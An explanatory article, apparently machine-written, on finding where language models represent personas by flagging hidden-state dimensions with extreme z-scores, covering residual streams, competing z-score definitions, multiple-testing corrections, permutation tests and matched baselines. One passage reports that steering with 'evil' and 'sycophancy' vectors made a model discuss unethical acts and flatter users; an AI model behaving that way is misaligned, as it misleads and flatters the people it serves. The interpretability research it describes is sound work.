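# Finding where a language model represents a persona by flagging hidden-state dimensions with extreme z-scores

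## Hidden states, dimensions, directions and personas

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. To do this, it converts the text it is given into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work internally, search those numbers for traces of a topic, a grammatical form or a fact. Some search for personas, meaning the traits, values and beliefs of a character. One simple method is to measure the normal values at each position in the list, then flag the positions whose values become extreme when a text expresses, say, an outgoing personality or a conservative outlook. The usual measure of extremeness is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and its normal average.

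Flagging extreme z-scores is appealing because if only a few dozen of several thousand hidden-state dimensions stand out for one persona, a researcher has specific dimensions to monitor or edit. It is harder to establish whether the model represents the persona in those dimensions. That depends on what the hidden-state values are and on what "represents" means.

### One sentence through the model

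*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) gives "I am quiet and don't socialize much" as an example of a statement that does not fit an extravert. The researchers ran hundreds of such statements through three models, including the instruction-following version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's paper on the model family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports an average of 3.94 characters per token for English, so these 35 characters come to about nine tokens. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, an ordered list of 4,096 numbers. These vectors pass through 32 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, often called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on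 each position separately.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the step as a sum of three terms. In compact notation,

$$h' = h + a + m,$$

where $h$ is a token's vector as it enters a layer, $h'$ is the same token's vector as it leaves, and $a$ and $m$ are the updates that the attention part and the feed-forward block compute from the incoming vectors. The formula is schematic. It leaves out the rescaling of the vector inside each layer, for instance, and in Llama the feed-forward block reads the vector after attention has already added to it.

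A hidden state is the vector for one token after a given layer. Papers also use the terms "activations", "embeddings" or "residual stream", the last of which refers to the running total that each layer adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

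A seven-word sentence that splits into nine tokens produces about 1.2 million hidden-state values (9 tokens × 32 layers × 4,096 dimensions), so researchers have to choose which ones to use. Llama 3 is a decoder-only model, so the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at "quiet", for example, is not affected by the later word "socialize". Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence, so Cintas and colleagues keep that token's vector at each layer and discard the others.

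The drawback of this choice is that the last hidden state is also used to predict the next token, and it reflects whichever word or punctuation mark comes last. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer models and found that the eventual prediction became the leading candidate late, first doing so at layer 9 on average. A hidden state from the last few layers may therefore contain a lot of information about the next word, along with any information about a persona.

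Researchers who study a model speaking in character usually average over tokens instead, since a character shows across a whole reply. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave models 275 roles such as "editor", "jester" and "oracle". They generated 1,200 replies per role, kept those in which the model took on the role, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of those replies, mostly at the middle layer. Using many replies matters as much as using many tokens, because the main axes along which the roles differ explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variation in hidden states in ordinary chat data. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues attribute the rest to the content and syntax of the replies, and averaging over 240 different questions cancels much of that. *PersonaManifold* (2026) also subtracts the activation that the model produces without any persona in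 the prompt. Averaging can lose a signal that appears at only a few tokens.

### Dimension, neuron and direction

A dimension is one numbered position in the hidden state: dimension 334 of Llama 3 8B is the 334th of its 4,096 numbers.

Neurons are the intermediate units of a layer's feed-forward block, as distinct from the dimensions of the hidden state. The block expands the hidden state's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a non-linear function to each, and compresses the result back to 4,096 numbers, which it adds to the hidden state. Each of the 14,336 neurons can therefore write to every dimension. Papers sometimes confuse the two terms. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, lists Llama 3 8B as having "4096 neurons per layer", a count that fits the dimensions of the hidden state. The count is usually the quickest way to tell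 which of the two a paper means.

A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, and a single dimension is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. For example, if neutral texts cluster around (0, 0) in dimensions 1 and 2, and extravert texts cluster around (3, 3), then extraversion lies along the diagonal. A text's score on this direction is the sum of its two coordinates, each multiplied by 0.71 (one over the square root of two, so that the direction has length one). An extravert text scores about 4.2 and a neutral one about 0.

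Now suppose that formal texts lie to the lower right, around (3, −3). Dimension 1 is 3 for both an extravert text and a formal one, so it can't distinguish them by itself. The position along the diagonal can, because it is 4.2 for the extravert text and 0 for the formal one. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things, as dimension 1 does here. The two properties are still completely separate in this drawing, but they lie along diagonals rather than along the axes.

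In theory, there is little reason to expect real models to use the axes. Every layer reads the hidden state and writes to it through matrices of adjustable weights, so one could rotate the space, rotate the matrices to match, and have the same model with different coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this on a 200-million-parameter model, after a small change to its normalisation step, and its prediction error barely changed. They reason that if the axes are arbitrary, a feature should spread over all $d$ dimensions and contribute roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each. For Llama 3 8B, that is $1/64$ of its size.

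In practice, training does make some axes different from the rest, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) restates from earlier work. A few dimensions also take huge values for reasons that may have nothing to do with a persona. So the rotation argument shows that a model need not store a trait on one axis, but it doesn't rule out that a model sometimes does.

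The case for single neurons is better, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result. Even so, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that neurons are often polysemantic, and says there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with individual coordinates. Dimension 334 in one model also has no particular counterpart in another. Oskin compared two models that differed only in their training seed and found that their concepts were represented in orientations about 90 degrees apart, no closer than chance.

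### The z-score

Dimensions differ in their normal level and in how much they vary, so a raw value means little. The z-score puts them on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the value in question, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same dimension over a baseline set, the texts that define what is normal. Suppose five baseline texts give dimension 334 the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.2. A new text with the value 1.1 has a z-score of (1.1 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 3, which is far out. If the standard deviation were 2, the same 1.1 would score 0.3 and nobody would look twice. (Where to put the cut-off, and how many dimensions cross it by luck, is a separate problem.)

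Checking z-scores one dimension at a time can miss a trait that lies along a diagonal direction, which combines many dimensions. Suppose a trait shifts a hundred dimensions by half a standard deviation each, and that these dimensions otherwise vary independently. None of them would look unusual on its own. But the direction that combines all hundred with equal weights shifts by five standard deviations, because the small shifts add up while the random variation largely cancels, so a search over directions would almost certainly find the trait.

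### Three things called a persona

Cintas and colleagues define a persona as a description in words of an imagined individual who belongs to a demographic group or has certain traits. Beckmann and Butlin's philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a stable profile of dispositions that one can recognise elsewhere and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. Studies differ even more in their experiments on personas than in how they define the term.

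In some experiments, the model processes a text that expresses a view, without being asked to agree with the view or adopt it. Cintas and colleagues did this with statements such as "I support marriage equality and LGBTQ rights" and recorded the hidden states. Anything that stands out in those hidden states reflects the text's viewpoint, or perhaps its vocabulary.

In others, the model is instructed to play a role, normally through a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. *PersonaManifold* uses about 2,000 of these prompts, including one for a pediatrician who avoids conflict and values harmony. The hidden states then come from the model as it answers questions in character.

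A chat model also has a character when nobody assigns it one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant". They distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces it, much as one distinguishes a character from its author.

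Some evidence suggests that a finding about one of these may carry over to another. Marks and colleagues point to internal features that are active when people in the training text are sycophantic or sarcastic, and that produce the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers inject them. They caution that features the model reuses may be easier to interpret than features it learns from scratch, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of reused features.

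A role does not fully replace a model's default behavior. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed the decisions of characters in simulated stories with and without their assigned personas. In about one choice in six, the model kept to its own, more cautious default where the persona would have acted more boldly. The hidden state of a model playing a reckless character could well contain some of both the character and the default. A role may also change how the model represents a statement. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) raises the possibility that a model represents a claim as false in its Assistant character but as true when it adopts a more sympathetic viewpoint. Dimensions flagged on written statements therefore may not track the model's own values.

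### What "represented here" can mean

In the weakest sense, a hidden state represents a persona if a researcher can use it to tell, better than chance, which persona is present. This is useful for monitoring, but it is easy to mistake differences in wording for differences in persona. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) warns that directions found by contrasting two sets of texts can retain patterns of wording and syntax from those texts. If the conservative statements in a dataset often contain the word "tradition", a dimension that tracks that word will appear to track political views.

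The stronger claim that persona information is found mainly in particular layers or dimensions requires a comparison with the rest of the model. Studies seem to disagree about the location. Cintas and colleagues saw large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, point to early feed-forward blocks and middle attention layers. Their technique copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes.

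These findings probably conflict less than they seem to. Cintas and colleagues measured where the hidden states of written statements differ most, whereas Poonia and Jain measured which components pass on the effect of an assigned role. Because layers add to the hidden state, what a middle layer writes can still be present, and more conspicuous, near the end. Late layers can therefore be the best place to detect a persona even if it affects the output through earlier layers. Beckmann and Butlin cite consistent results, in which adding a persona direction to the hidden state has its effect in a narrow band of central layers and almost none in late ones.

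To support the strongest claim, that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene in the model's computation. In ablation, the researcher sets a dimension or neuron to zero, or to its average, and observes how the output changes. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers took the difference in activity between replies with and without a trait and added it to the model's hidden state. Adding the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and adding the "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user.

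Steering tests whether pushing the hidden state in some direction is enough to change a model's behaviour, though a hard push can drive the model into states it would rarely reach on its own. For example, Lu and colleagues found that strong steering away from the Assistant often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on a dimension, but it can miss a real role if other dimensions carry the same information. Cintas and colleagues used neither method, so their results show which dimensions a persona can be read from, but not whether the model relies on them.

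## The z-score rule, step by step, with numbers

The z-score procedure takes a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the texts to compare, the standard deviation to divide by and the cut-off. The numbers below are based on the set-up of Cintas and colleagues, who had 300 statements that match each persona and 300 that do not.

1. Choose the persona texts and the baseline texts, here the 300 matching and the 300 non-matching statements. Keep some further texts of both kinds for step 6.
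2. Choose a layer and a token position, run every text through the model and store the hidden states. For the last token at one layer, this gives a table with 600 rows, one per text, and 4,096 columns, one per dimension.
3. For each dimension $j$, compute the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over the baseline rows only.
4. Compute the mean $\bar{x}_j$ over the persona rows and standardise it: $z_j = (\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$.
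5. Flag dimension $j$ if $|z_j|$ is greater than a threshold chosen in advance, such as 3. The absolute value matters because a persona can lower a dimension as well as raise it.
6. Compute $z_j$ again on the texts kept back, and drop any dimension that no longer passes.

For example, a dimension might have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20 over the baseline statements, and a mean of 0.75 over the persona statements. Its z-score would be (0.75 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 3.25, which is above a cut-off of 3.

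No published study seems to apply a plain z-score cut-off to persona hidden states. Cintas and colleagues rank each value among the baseline values (an empirical p-value) instead of standardising it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, apply a threshold to the effect size of neurons. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, use a z-score cut-off on hidden-state dimensions, but to tell school subjects apart. They count a dimension as active for an exam question if its value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, then look for dimensions whose rate of activity differs by more than 30 percentage points between biology and mathematics.

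### Four calculations that share the name

The worked example divides a difference between means by the spread across individual texts. At least three other calculations are also called z-scores, and the same dimension can score 3.25 on one and nearly 40 on another.

The textbook version standardises the value from a single text. If one new statement has the value 0.75 in our dimension, its z-score is 3.25. If the baseline values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about one neutral text in 870 would be that far from the mean in either direction.

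The arithmetic is the same when a persona mean replaces the single text, but the result is an effect size, which measures how far apart the two group means are relative to the variation within the groups. The standard effect size, Cohen's $d$, divides by the pooled standard deviation of both groups instead of the baseline's alone. If the persona statements have a larger standard deviation than the baseline ones, say 0.30, the pooled figure is about 0.255 and $d$ is 2.55 instead of 3.25. If both groups are normal with equal spread, sorting texts by a cut-off halfway between the means gets about 95 per cent right when $d$ is 3.25, 66 per cent when it is 0.8 and 55 per cent when it is 0.25.

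Zheng and colleagues use this version. They take 1,000 pairs of texts per trait, one high in the trait and one low, and keep a neuron if $|d|$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.8 and the raw difference between the means is also among the largest. Together, the two conditions leave about 70 neurons per layer. The second is useful because dividing a tiny shift by a small standard deviation can give a large $|d|$. Zheng and colleagues call the first condition "statistical significance", which is a misnomer because $d$ measures the size of a difference, and a cut-off of 0.8 keeps only large ones.

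Significance depends on the third calculation, which divides the difference between the means by its standard error, the amount by which that difference would typically vary from one sample of texts to the next:

$$z = \frac{\bar{x}_P - \bar{x}_B}{\sigma\sqrt{1/n_P + 1/n_B}}$$

Here $P$ and $B$ stand for the persona and baseline groups, $n$ is the number of texts in each group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across individual texts. With 300 texts per group, the square root is about 0.082. The standard error for our dimension is therefore about 0.016, and its difference of 0.65 gives a z-score of 39.8.

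More texts shrink the standard error, so this score grows with the size of the dataset even if the persona's effect stays the same. With 300 texts per group, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations gives 0.25 / 0.0816 = 3.06, which passes a cut-off of 3 even though the dimension sorts texts barely better than chance. With the 1,000 texts per group in Zheng and colleagues' dataset, an effect of about 0.13 would be enough. Any two collections of writing differ at least slightly on nearly every dimension, so with enough texts nearly every dimension will pass.

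The fourth calculation standardises each of the 4,096 numbers in one hidden state using the mean and standard deviation of those same numbers, without a baseline set. Suppose the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Our dimension, at 0.75, scores only 1.5. Another dimension that is near 6 in every text scores about 12, whatever the persona, so this version mostly finds dimensions that are always large. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports 12 such dimensions in the last layer of Llama 3 8B. Their z-scores against the whole layer averaged 11.9, and each dimension was extreme for at least half of 50,000 text passages. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also compares values with a layer-wide average and finds the most extreme ones in a few fixed dimensions.

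| Calculation | Divisor | Score of the worked dimension | Typical spread of the score if the persona makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text against the baseline | Standard deviation of baseline texts | 3.25, for a text at 0.75 | About 1 |
| Persona mean, as an effect size | Standard deviation of texts | 3.25 | About 0.08 |
| Persona mean, by standard error | Standard error of the difference | 39.8 | About 1 |
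| One value within its own vector | Standard deviation of the 4,096 numbers | 1.5 in the example | No fixed value |

The last column shows why a cut-off chosen for one version cannot be reused for another. A score of 3 is three times the typical deviation due to chance in the first and third rows, but about 37 times that deviation in the second.

### Why ten personas can't produce a z-score of 3

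A researcher may want to compare personas with each other rather than with neutral text. Each persona then contributes one mean per dimension, and the natural approach is to standardise each persona's mean against the means of the whole set. With ten personas, no z-score can reach 3, however much one persona differs from the rest.

The reason is that an extreme item inflates the standard deviation that it is about to face. Suppose one of $n$ items lies a distance $e$ above the mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other $n-1$ items must lie a total of $e$ below it. Their squared deviations are smallest if they share that total equally, at $e/(n-1)$ each. The sum of all the squared deviations is then at least

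$$e^2 + \frac{e^2}{n-1} = \frac{n\,e^2}{n-1}.$$

Dividing by $n-1$ gives the variance, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation $s$ of at least $e\sqrt{n}/(n-1)$. So

$$\frac{e}{s} \le \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, credit this bound to a 1988 paper by Shiffler. It comes to 2.85 for ten items and 3.02 for eleven. For the fourteen personas of Cintas and colleagues it would be 3.47, and for their four political personas only 1.5. Even these ceilings require all the other personas to have identical values. (Some software divides by $n$ where the formula here has $n-1$. The ceiling for ten personas is then exactly 3, which a rule of "greater than 3" still excludes.)

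When two personas both produce extreme values, each can lower the other's z-score. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example of ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The last two are clearly outliers, but their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91. Similarly, a dimension that responds strongly to both extraversion and openness, and to nothing else, could fail a cut-off of 2.

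Their remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median:

$$M = \frac{0.6745\,(x - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score for normal data, and they suggest a cut-off of 3.5. The two outliers now score 25.86 and 26.31, because a couple of extreme values hardly move a median. Grubbs' test, a formal alternative, uses the ordinary z-score of the most extreme item with a cut-off that depends on the sample size. The cut-off formula in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, multiplies the ceiling $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ by a factor below one. For ten items at the usual 5 per cent error rate, the cut-off is 2.29. That is for a single dimension, and testing thousands pushes it closer to the ceiling.

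Leaving the tested persona out of its own baseline also helps, since this removes the ceiling on its z-score. But the estimate of the spread is then noisy, because it comes from only nine personas. If the values for all ten personas come from the same normal distribution, about 2.2 per cent of dimensions will have an absolute z-score above 3 by chance, or nearly 90 out of 4,096.

### How many dimensions pass by luck

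A single draw from a standard normal distribution reaches 3 or more with a probability of only 0.00135. But Iglewicz and Hoaglin point out that the largest of 40 draws reaches 3 about 5.3 per cent of the time, and the largest of 100 about 12.6 per cent. The z-score rule checks 4,096 dimensions in a hidden state and flags extreme values in both directions. The expected number of false flags is the number of dimensions times the probability that a single dimension passes the threshold by chance.

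| Cut-off | Normal values, one layer | Normal values, 32 layers | Heavy-tailed values, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 186 | 5,964 | 202 |
| 3 | 11 | 354 | 48 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 8.3 | 15 |

A researcher who standardises one text and reports eleven dimensions beyond 3 as "persona dimensions" has found about as many as chance would produce. Repetition across texts is much better evidence. A normally distributed dimension passes 3 in about one neutral text out of 370, so if a dimension passes in 90 out of 300 persona texts, chance isn't a plausible explanation. The frequency count that Roh and colleagues use benefits from this repetition.

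The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag at or below 5 per cent, each of 4,096 dimensions is tested at an error rate of 0.05 / 4,096, or about 0.000012. If the values are normally distributed, the cut-off is a z-score of about 4.4. Searching all 32 layers involves 131,072 dimensions and raises the cut-off to about 5.1, and searching every layer for fourteen personas raises it to about 5.6. The cut-off rises slowly with the number of tests because the tails of the normal distribution thin out quickly.

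These counts don't apply to the procedure in the six steps, because a persona mean divided by the standard deviation of single texts doesn't have a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis (the assumption that the persona makes no difference). Averages vary much less than single texts do. With 300 texts per group, the score of a dimension unaffected by the persona has a standard deviation of 0.082, not 1. The expected number of scores beyond 3 by chance is effectively zero, and any score beyond about 0.36 is already significant after Bonferroni correction for one layer. Subtracting "eleven expected false positives" from the list would therefore correct for an error that the method doesn't make. A cut-off of 3 flags only very large differences, and it would miss most dimensions that differ reliably but modestly.

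For the other versions, the counts from the normal distribution can be too low. The last column of the table uses a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. It looks like a bell curve in the middle but produces extreme values far more often. At a cut-off of 2 the difference is negligible, but at 4 the count is more than 50 times the normal one, so stricter cut-offs depend more on the exact shape of the tails. Without any assumption about the shape, the only guarantee is that at most a ninth of values lie three or more standard deviations from the mean, which would allow 455 dimensions. Heavy tails are the biggest problem when a researcher standardises single texts. The mean of 300 texts is much closer to normal, unless a few enormous values dominate it.

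Correlation between dimensions leaves the expected number of false flags unchanged but makes them occur in clumps. In an extreme case, the 4,096 dimensions would form about 41 blocks of a hundred, with the dimensions in each block perfectly correlated. A cut-off of 3 would still produce eleven false flags on average, but nine searches out of ten would produce none, and the tenth would usually produce a hundred that moved together and could easily be mistaken for a real finding. The Bonferroni correction remains valid here, though it is stricter than necessary.

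Hidden states probably resemble the blocks more than they resemble 4,096 independent numbers. Lu and colleagues needed only 4 to 19 axes to account for 70 per cent of the variation between the average hidden states of several hundred roles. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* uses a single number for this purpose. For persona prompts given to a 94-layer Qwen3 model, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the participation ratio at each layer,

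$$PR = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the main axes. If ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If three axes have variances of 8, 1 and 1, it is 100 / 66, or about 1.5, since one axis accounts for most of the variation. To judge how false flags will clump, a researcher would compute it over baseline texts, because the relevant correlations are those of the noise. It gives only a rough idea, and it isn't a number to put in place of 4,096 in the Bonferroni formula.

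### Tolerating a few errors, or shuffling the labels

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false flag, which is stricter than most searches need. A researcher who wants candidates for further tests may accept a small share of false flags. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a chosen level $q$.

The researcher first converts each score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least as extreme if the persona makes no difference, and sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. The next step is to find the largest rank $k$ for which

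$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flag every dimension up to that rank. Suppose $q$ is 0.05 and the rule flags 200 of 4,096 dimensions. The 200th p-value must then be at most 0.00244, which corresponds to a score of about 3.03. Noise alone would put about ten dimensions beyond that point, and ten is 5 per cent of 200. If only one dimension stands out, it has to meet the Bonferroni cut-off of 4.4. So the threshold adapts to how much there is to find. The guarantee covers independent dimensions and some forms of positive correlation. A more cautious version, valid for any correlation, divides $q$ by about 8.9 when there are 4,096 dimensions.

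This still requires trustworthy p-values. Label permutation provides them without assuming normal tails or independent dimensions. The researcher pools the 600 hidden states, randomly labels 300 "persona" and 300 "baseline", recomputes the score of every dimension, and records the largest absolute score among the 4,096. After 1,000 shuffles, the cut-off is the 950th recorded score in ascending order, because by chance at least one dimension would exceed it in only about 5 per cent of cases. Only the labels are shuffled, so each hidden state stays intact and the shuffled data have the same heavy tails and correlations as the real data.

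Taking the maximum also saves computation. With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value of a single dimension cannot fall below 1 in 1,001, so no dimension could meet a Bonferroni limit of 0.000012. Meeting that limit would take nearly 82,000 shuffles.

Researchers can shuffle labels to get a baseline for almost any statistic. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) tests whether text about three parts of an influencer's persona forms separate clusters. It uses the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items lie closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The average score was 0.37 with the real labels and −0.001 with random ones. The 0.37 would be hard to interpret without the second number, which is the score to expect when the labels are unrelated to the text.

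A shuffle must keep dependent items together. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) has 96 results per model, but they come from only 16 traits in six modalities, so its permutation test applies the same random relabelling of the traits to all six modalities. Persona statements can easily have the same problem. A language model wrote the ones that Cintas and colleagues use, and models tend to repeat themselves. Suppose that 300 statements were 30 ideas with ten paraphrases each, and that paraphrases produced identical hidden states. The true standard error would be √10 times the calculated one, and the earlier 3.06 would drop to 0.97. Shuffling whole ideas instead of single sentences would reveal the mistake.

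Step 6 of the procedure checks the dimensions on fresh texts, because a dimension that passes by luck also looks stronger than it is. In the standard-error version with 300 texts per group, noise dimensions that pass the threshold of 3 show an average effect of about 0.27 standard deviations in the texts used to select them and about zero in new ones. In fewer than one in fifty searches would at least one of the eleven noise dimensions expected at first pass again in the same direction. Roh and colleagues follow this practice, using 50 questions per subject to identify dimensions and another 50 to evaluate them. Fresh texts from the same source will share its quirks, so this check does not correct for a badly chosen baseline.

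### Baseline texts that differ only in persona

Correcting for chance does not show what a real difference represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that predicted emotion. The paper reproduces the problem in BERT, a language model, with random weights. It passes 300 film-review sentences through the untrained network and tests whether each layer's main axes of variation correlate with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations pass the usual p < 0.05 threshold, though a correction for multiple tests would be expected to remove them.

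The harder cases are effects that clearly exceed chance but are no larger than those in a random network. A classifier trained on the random network's layers predicted sentiment better than chance. That makes sense, because even random weights turn different words into different vectors, and positive and negative reviews use different words. A permutation test would not remove such an effect, since the vectors do differ between the groups. A useful control for a persona search is therefore to repeat it on a copy of the model with random weights. Dimension 700 of the copy does not correspond to dimension 700 of the original, so one would compare the number and strength of the flags in each model. If the copy yields as many strong flags, vocabulary can account for the result.

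It is better still to choose baseline texts that resemble the persona texts in everything but the persona, including sentiment. Statements that express neuroticism are mostly gloomy, so if the baseline statements are cheerful, any dimension that tracks gloom will look like a "neuroticism dimension". In the worked example, the dimension had a persona mean of 0.75 and a baseline mean of 0.10, which gave a score of 3.25. If the persona is neuroticism, a second baseline could use gloomy statements that aren't neurotic, such as reports of failed harvests. If that baseline had a mean of 0.70 and the same standard deviation of 0.20, the score would fall to 0.25. The standard-error version would still give 3.06 with 300 texts per group, so someone relying on a significance test alone could mistake this small difference for a finding.

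Topic needs the same treatment. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) locates neurons that respond to contrasting personality prompts and finds that their activity varies significantly with the situation's topic, and that similar topics produce similar patterns. If the extravert texts are about parties and the baseline texts are about tax returns, the difference in topic will contribute to every score.

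If researchers average hidden states over tokens, differences in text length change the spread as well as the mean. Suppose, for simplicity, that a dimension varies independently from token to token. The standard deviation of averages over 10 tokens is then √10, or about 3.2, times that of averages over 100 tokens. A researcher who standardises 10-token persona texts against 100-token baseline texts therefore divides by a standard deviation that is 3.2 times too small, and around 1,400 of 4,096 dimensions would pass a cut-off of 3 for a single short text with no persona in it. Real tokens are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but the error is in the same direction. Using only the last token avoids the averaging problem, though the persona and baseline texts should then end in the same word or punctuation mark.

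Pairs are the most convenient way to match several properties at once. The researcher writes each persona text and its counterpart on the same topic, at the same length and in the same tone, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and tests whether the average difference is zero. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two texts share. If the values within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations produces a z-score of 4.33 with 300 pairs, compared with 3.06 for unpaired texts. When matched texts are unavailable, a regression can estimate the persona's effect on each dimension while adjusting for length and sentiment. This works only if the groups overlap, because no adjustment can separate gloom from neuroticism when every neurotic text is gloomy and no baseline text is.

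A baseline can also be matched too closely. Extraverts talk about parties more than introverts do, and neurotic people express more negative feelings, so a baseline that equalises every topic and emotion removes part of what "extravert" and "neurotic" mean. It may leave only a few stock phrases to tell the groups apart. A loosely matched baseline may be the more realistic test for a monitor that has to recognise extravert text in ordinary use, but claiming that a particular dimension represents extraversion rather than parties requires a strictly matched baseline.

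## Fourteen personas in Llama 3 8B, located by scanning for unusual activations

Cintas and colleagues use a ranking method called Deep Scan instead of z-scores, and it judges dimensions in groups rather than one at a time. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, it flagged between 1,167 and 1,210 of the 4,096 dimensions for each of three personality traits. Persona statements can be identified very accurately from those dimensions, but it is unclear whether a different set of about a thousand would be any less accurate.

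### The statements

The statements come from a public collection that Ethan Perez and colleagues had a language model write for a 2023 study. The prompts asked for statements that people with a given persona would agree with and others would disagree with. A model also labelled each statement as matching the persona or not, and gave a confidence score. Cintas and colleagues kept only statements whose labels had a confidence of at least 0.85, and only personas with enough matching and non-matching statements left.

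Five of the fourteen personas are the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness, extraversion and neuroticism). Another five are ethical positions (virtue ethics, cultural relativism, deontology, utilitarianism and moral nihilism). The remaining four are political (conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ rights).

The baseline for each persona is a mix of non-matching statements, which such a person supposedly wouldn't make. These statements don't have to express the opposite persona. For example, "Women should be subservient to men" counts as non-matching for the liberal persona but does not appear among the conservative statements.

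Some of these baselines resemble the persona statements much more than others. A non-matching example for agreeableness is "I rudely insist on having things done my own way", which differs from a kind statement in tone and in nearly every word. A non-matching example for utilitarianism is an argument for maximising average happiness instead of total happiness, which uses much the same vocabulary as a utilitarian statement. If these examples are typical, any method should locate personality personas more easily than ethical ones, even if the model represents both equally clearly.

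### Which layers separate the statements

To choose a layer, Cintas and colleagues ran the statements through the instruction-following versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and IBM's Granite 7B, which each have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. At each layer, they reduced the last token's hidden states to their main axes of variation and measured how far apart the matching and non-matching groups were. The centres of the two groups were farthest apart in layers 20 to 31, which is the main evidence for their conclusion that personas differ strongly only in the final third of the layers.

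Distance is a poor measure for comparing layers, because hidden states tend to grow as each layer adds to them. If every number in a late layer were 50 times larger than in an early one, the distance between the groups would also be 50 times larger, but the groups would be no easier to tell apart. The silhouette score avoids this problem, because it depends only on the ratio of distances within and between the groups, so a change of scale cancels out. These are the averages over the personas:

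| Model | Distance, layer 1 | Distance, layer 31 | Silhouette, layer 1 | Silhouette, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.41 | 27.5 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 5.6 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Granite 7B, nine personas | 0.28 | 17.6 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Granite 7B, other five personas | 0.26 | 2,074 to 27,948 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

In Mistral, the distance grows fiftyfold, but the silhouette score falls for all fourteen personas. The Davies–Bouldin score, another scale-free measure, also gets worse for all fourteen, while a third, the Calinski–Harabasz score, improves for nine. On this evidence, Mistral's last layer doesn't separate personas better than its second layer, whereas Llama's last layer does on every measure.

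The fourteen distances at Llama's last layer all lie between 26.8 and 28.2, although the personas are as different as extraversion and opposition to immigration. Unrelated beliefs and traits are unlikely to move the hidden state by such similar amounts. A more likely explanation is a difference in form that all the datasets share, such as how the sentences end, because the last token's hidden state is sensitive to that. This is an inference from the distances and would need to be checked against the statements themselves.

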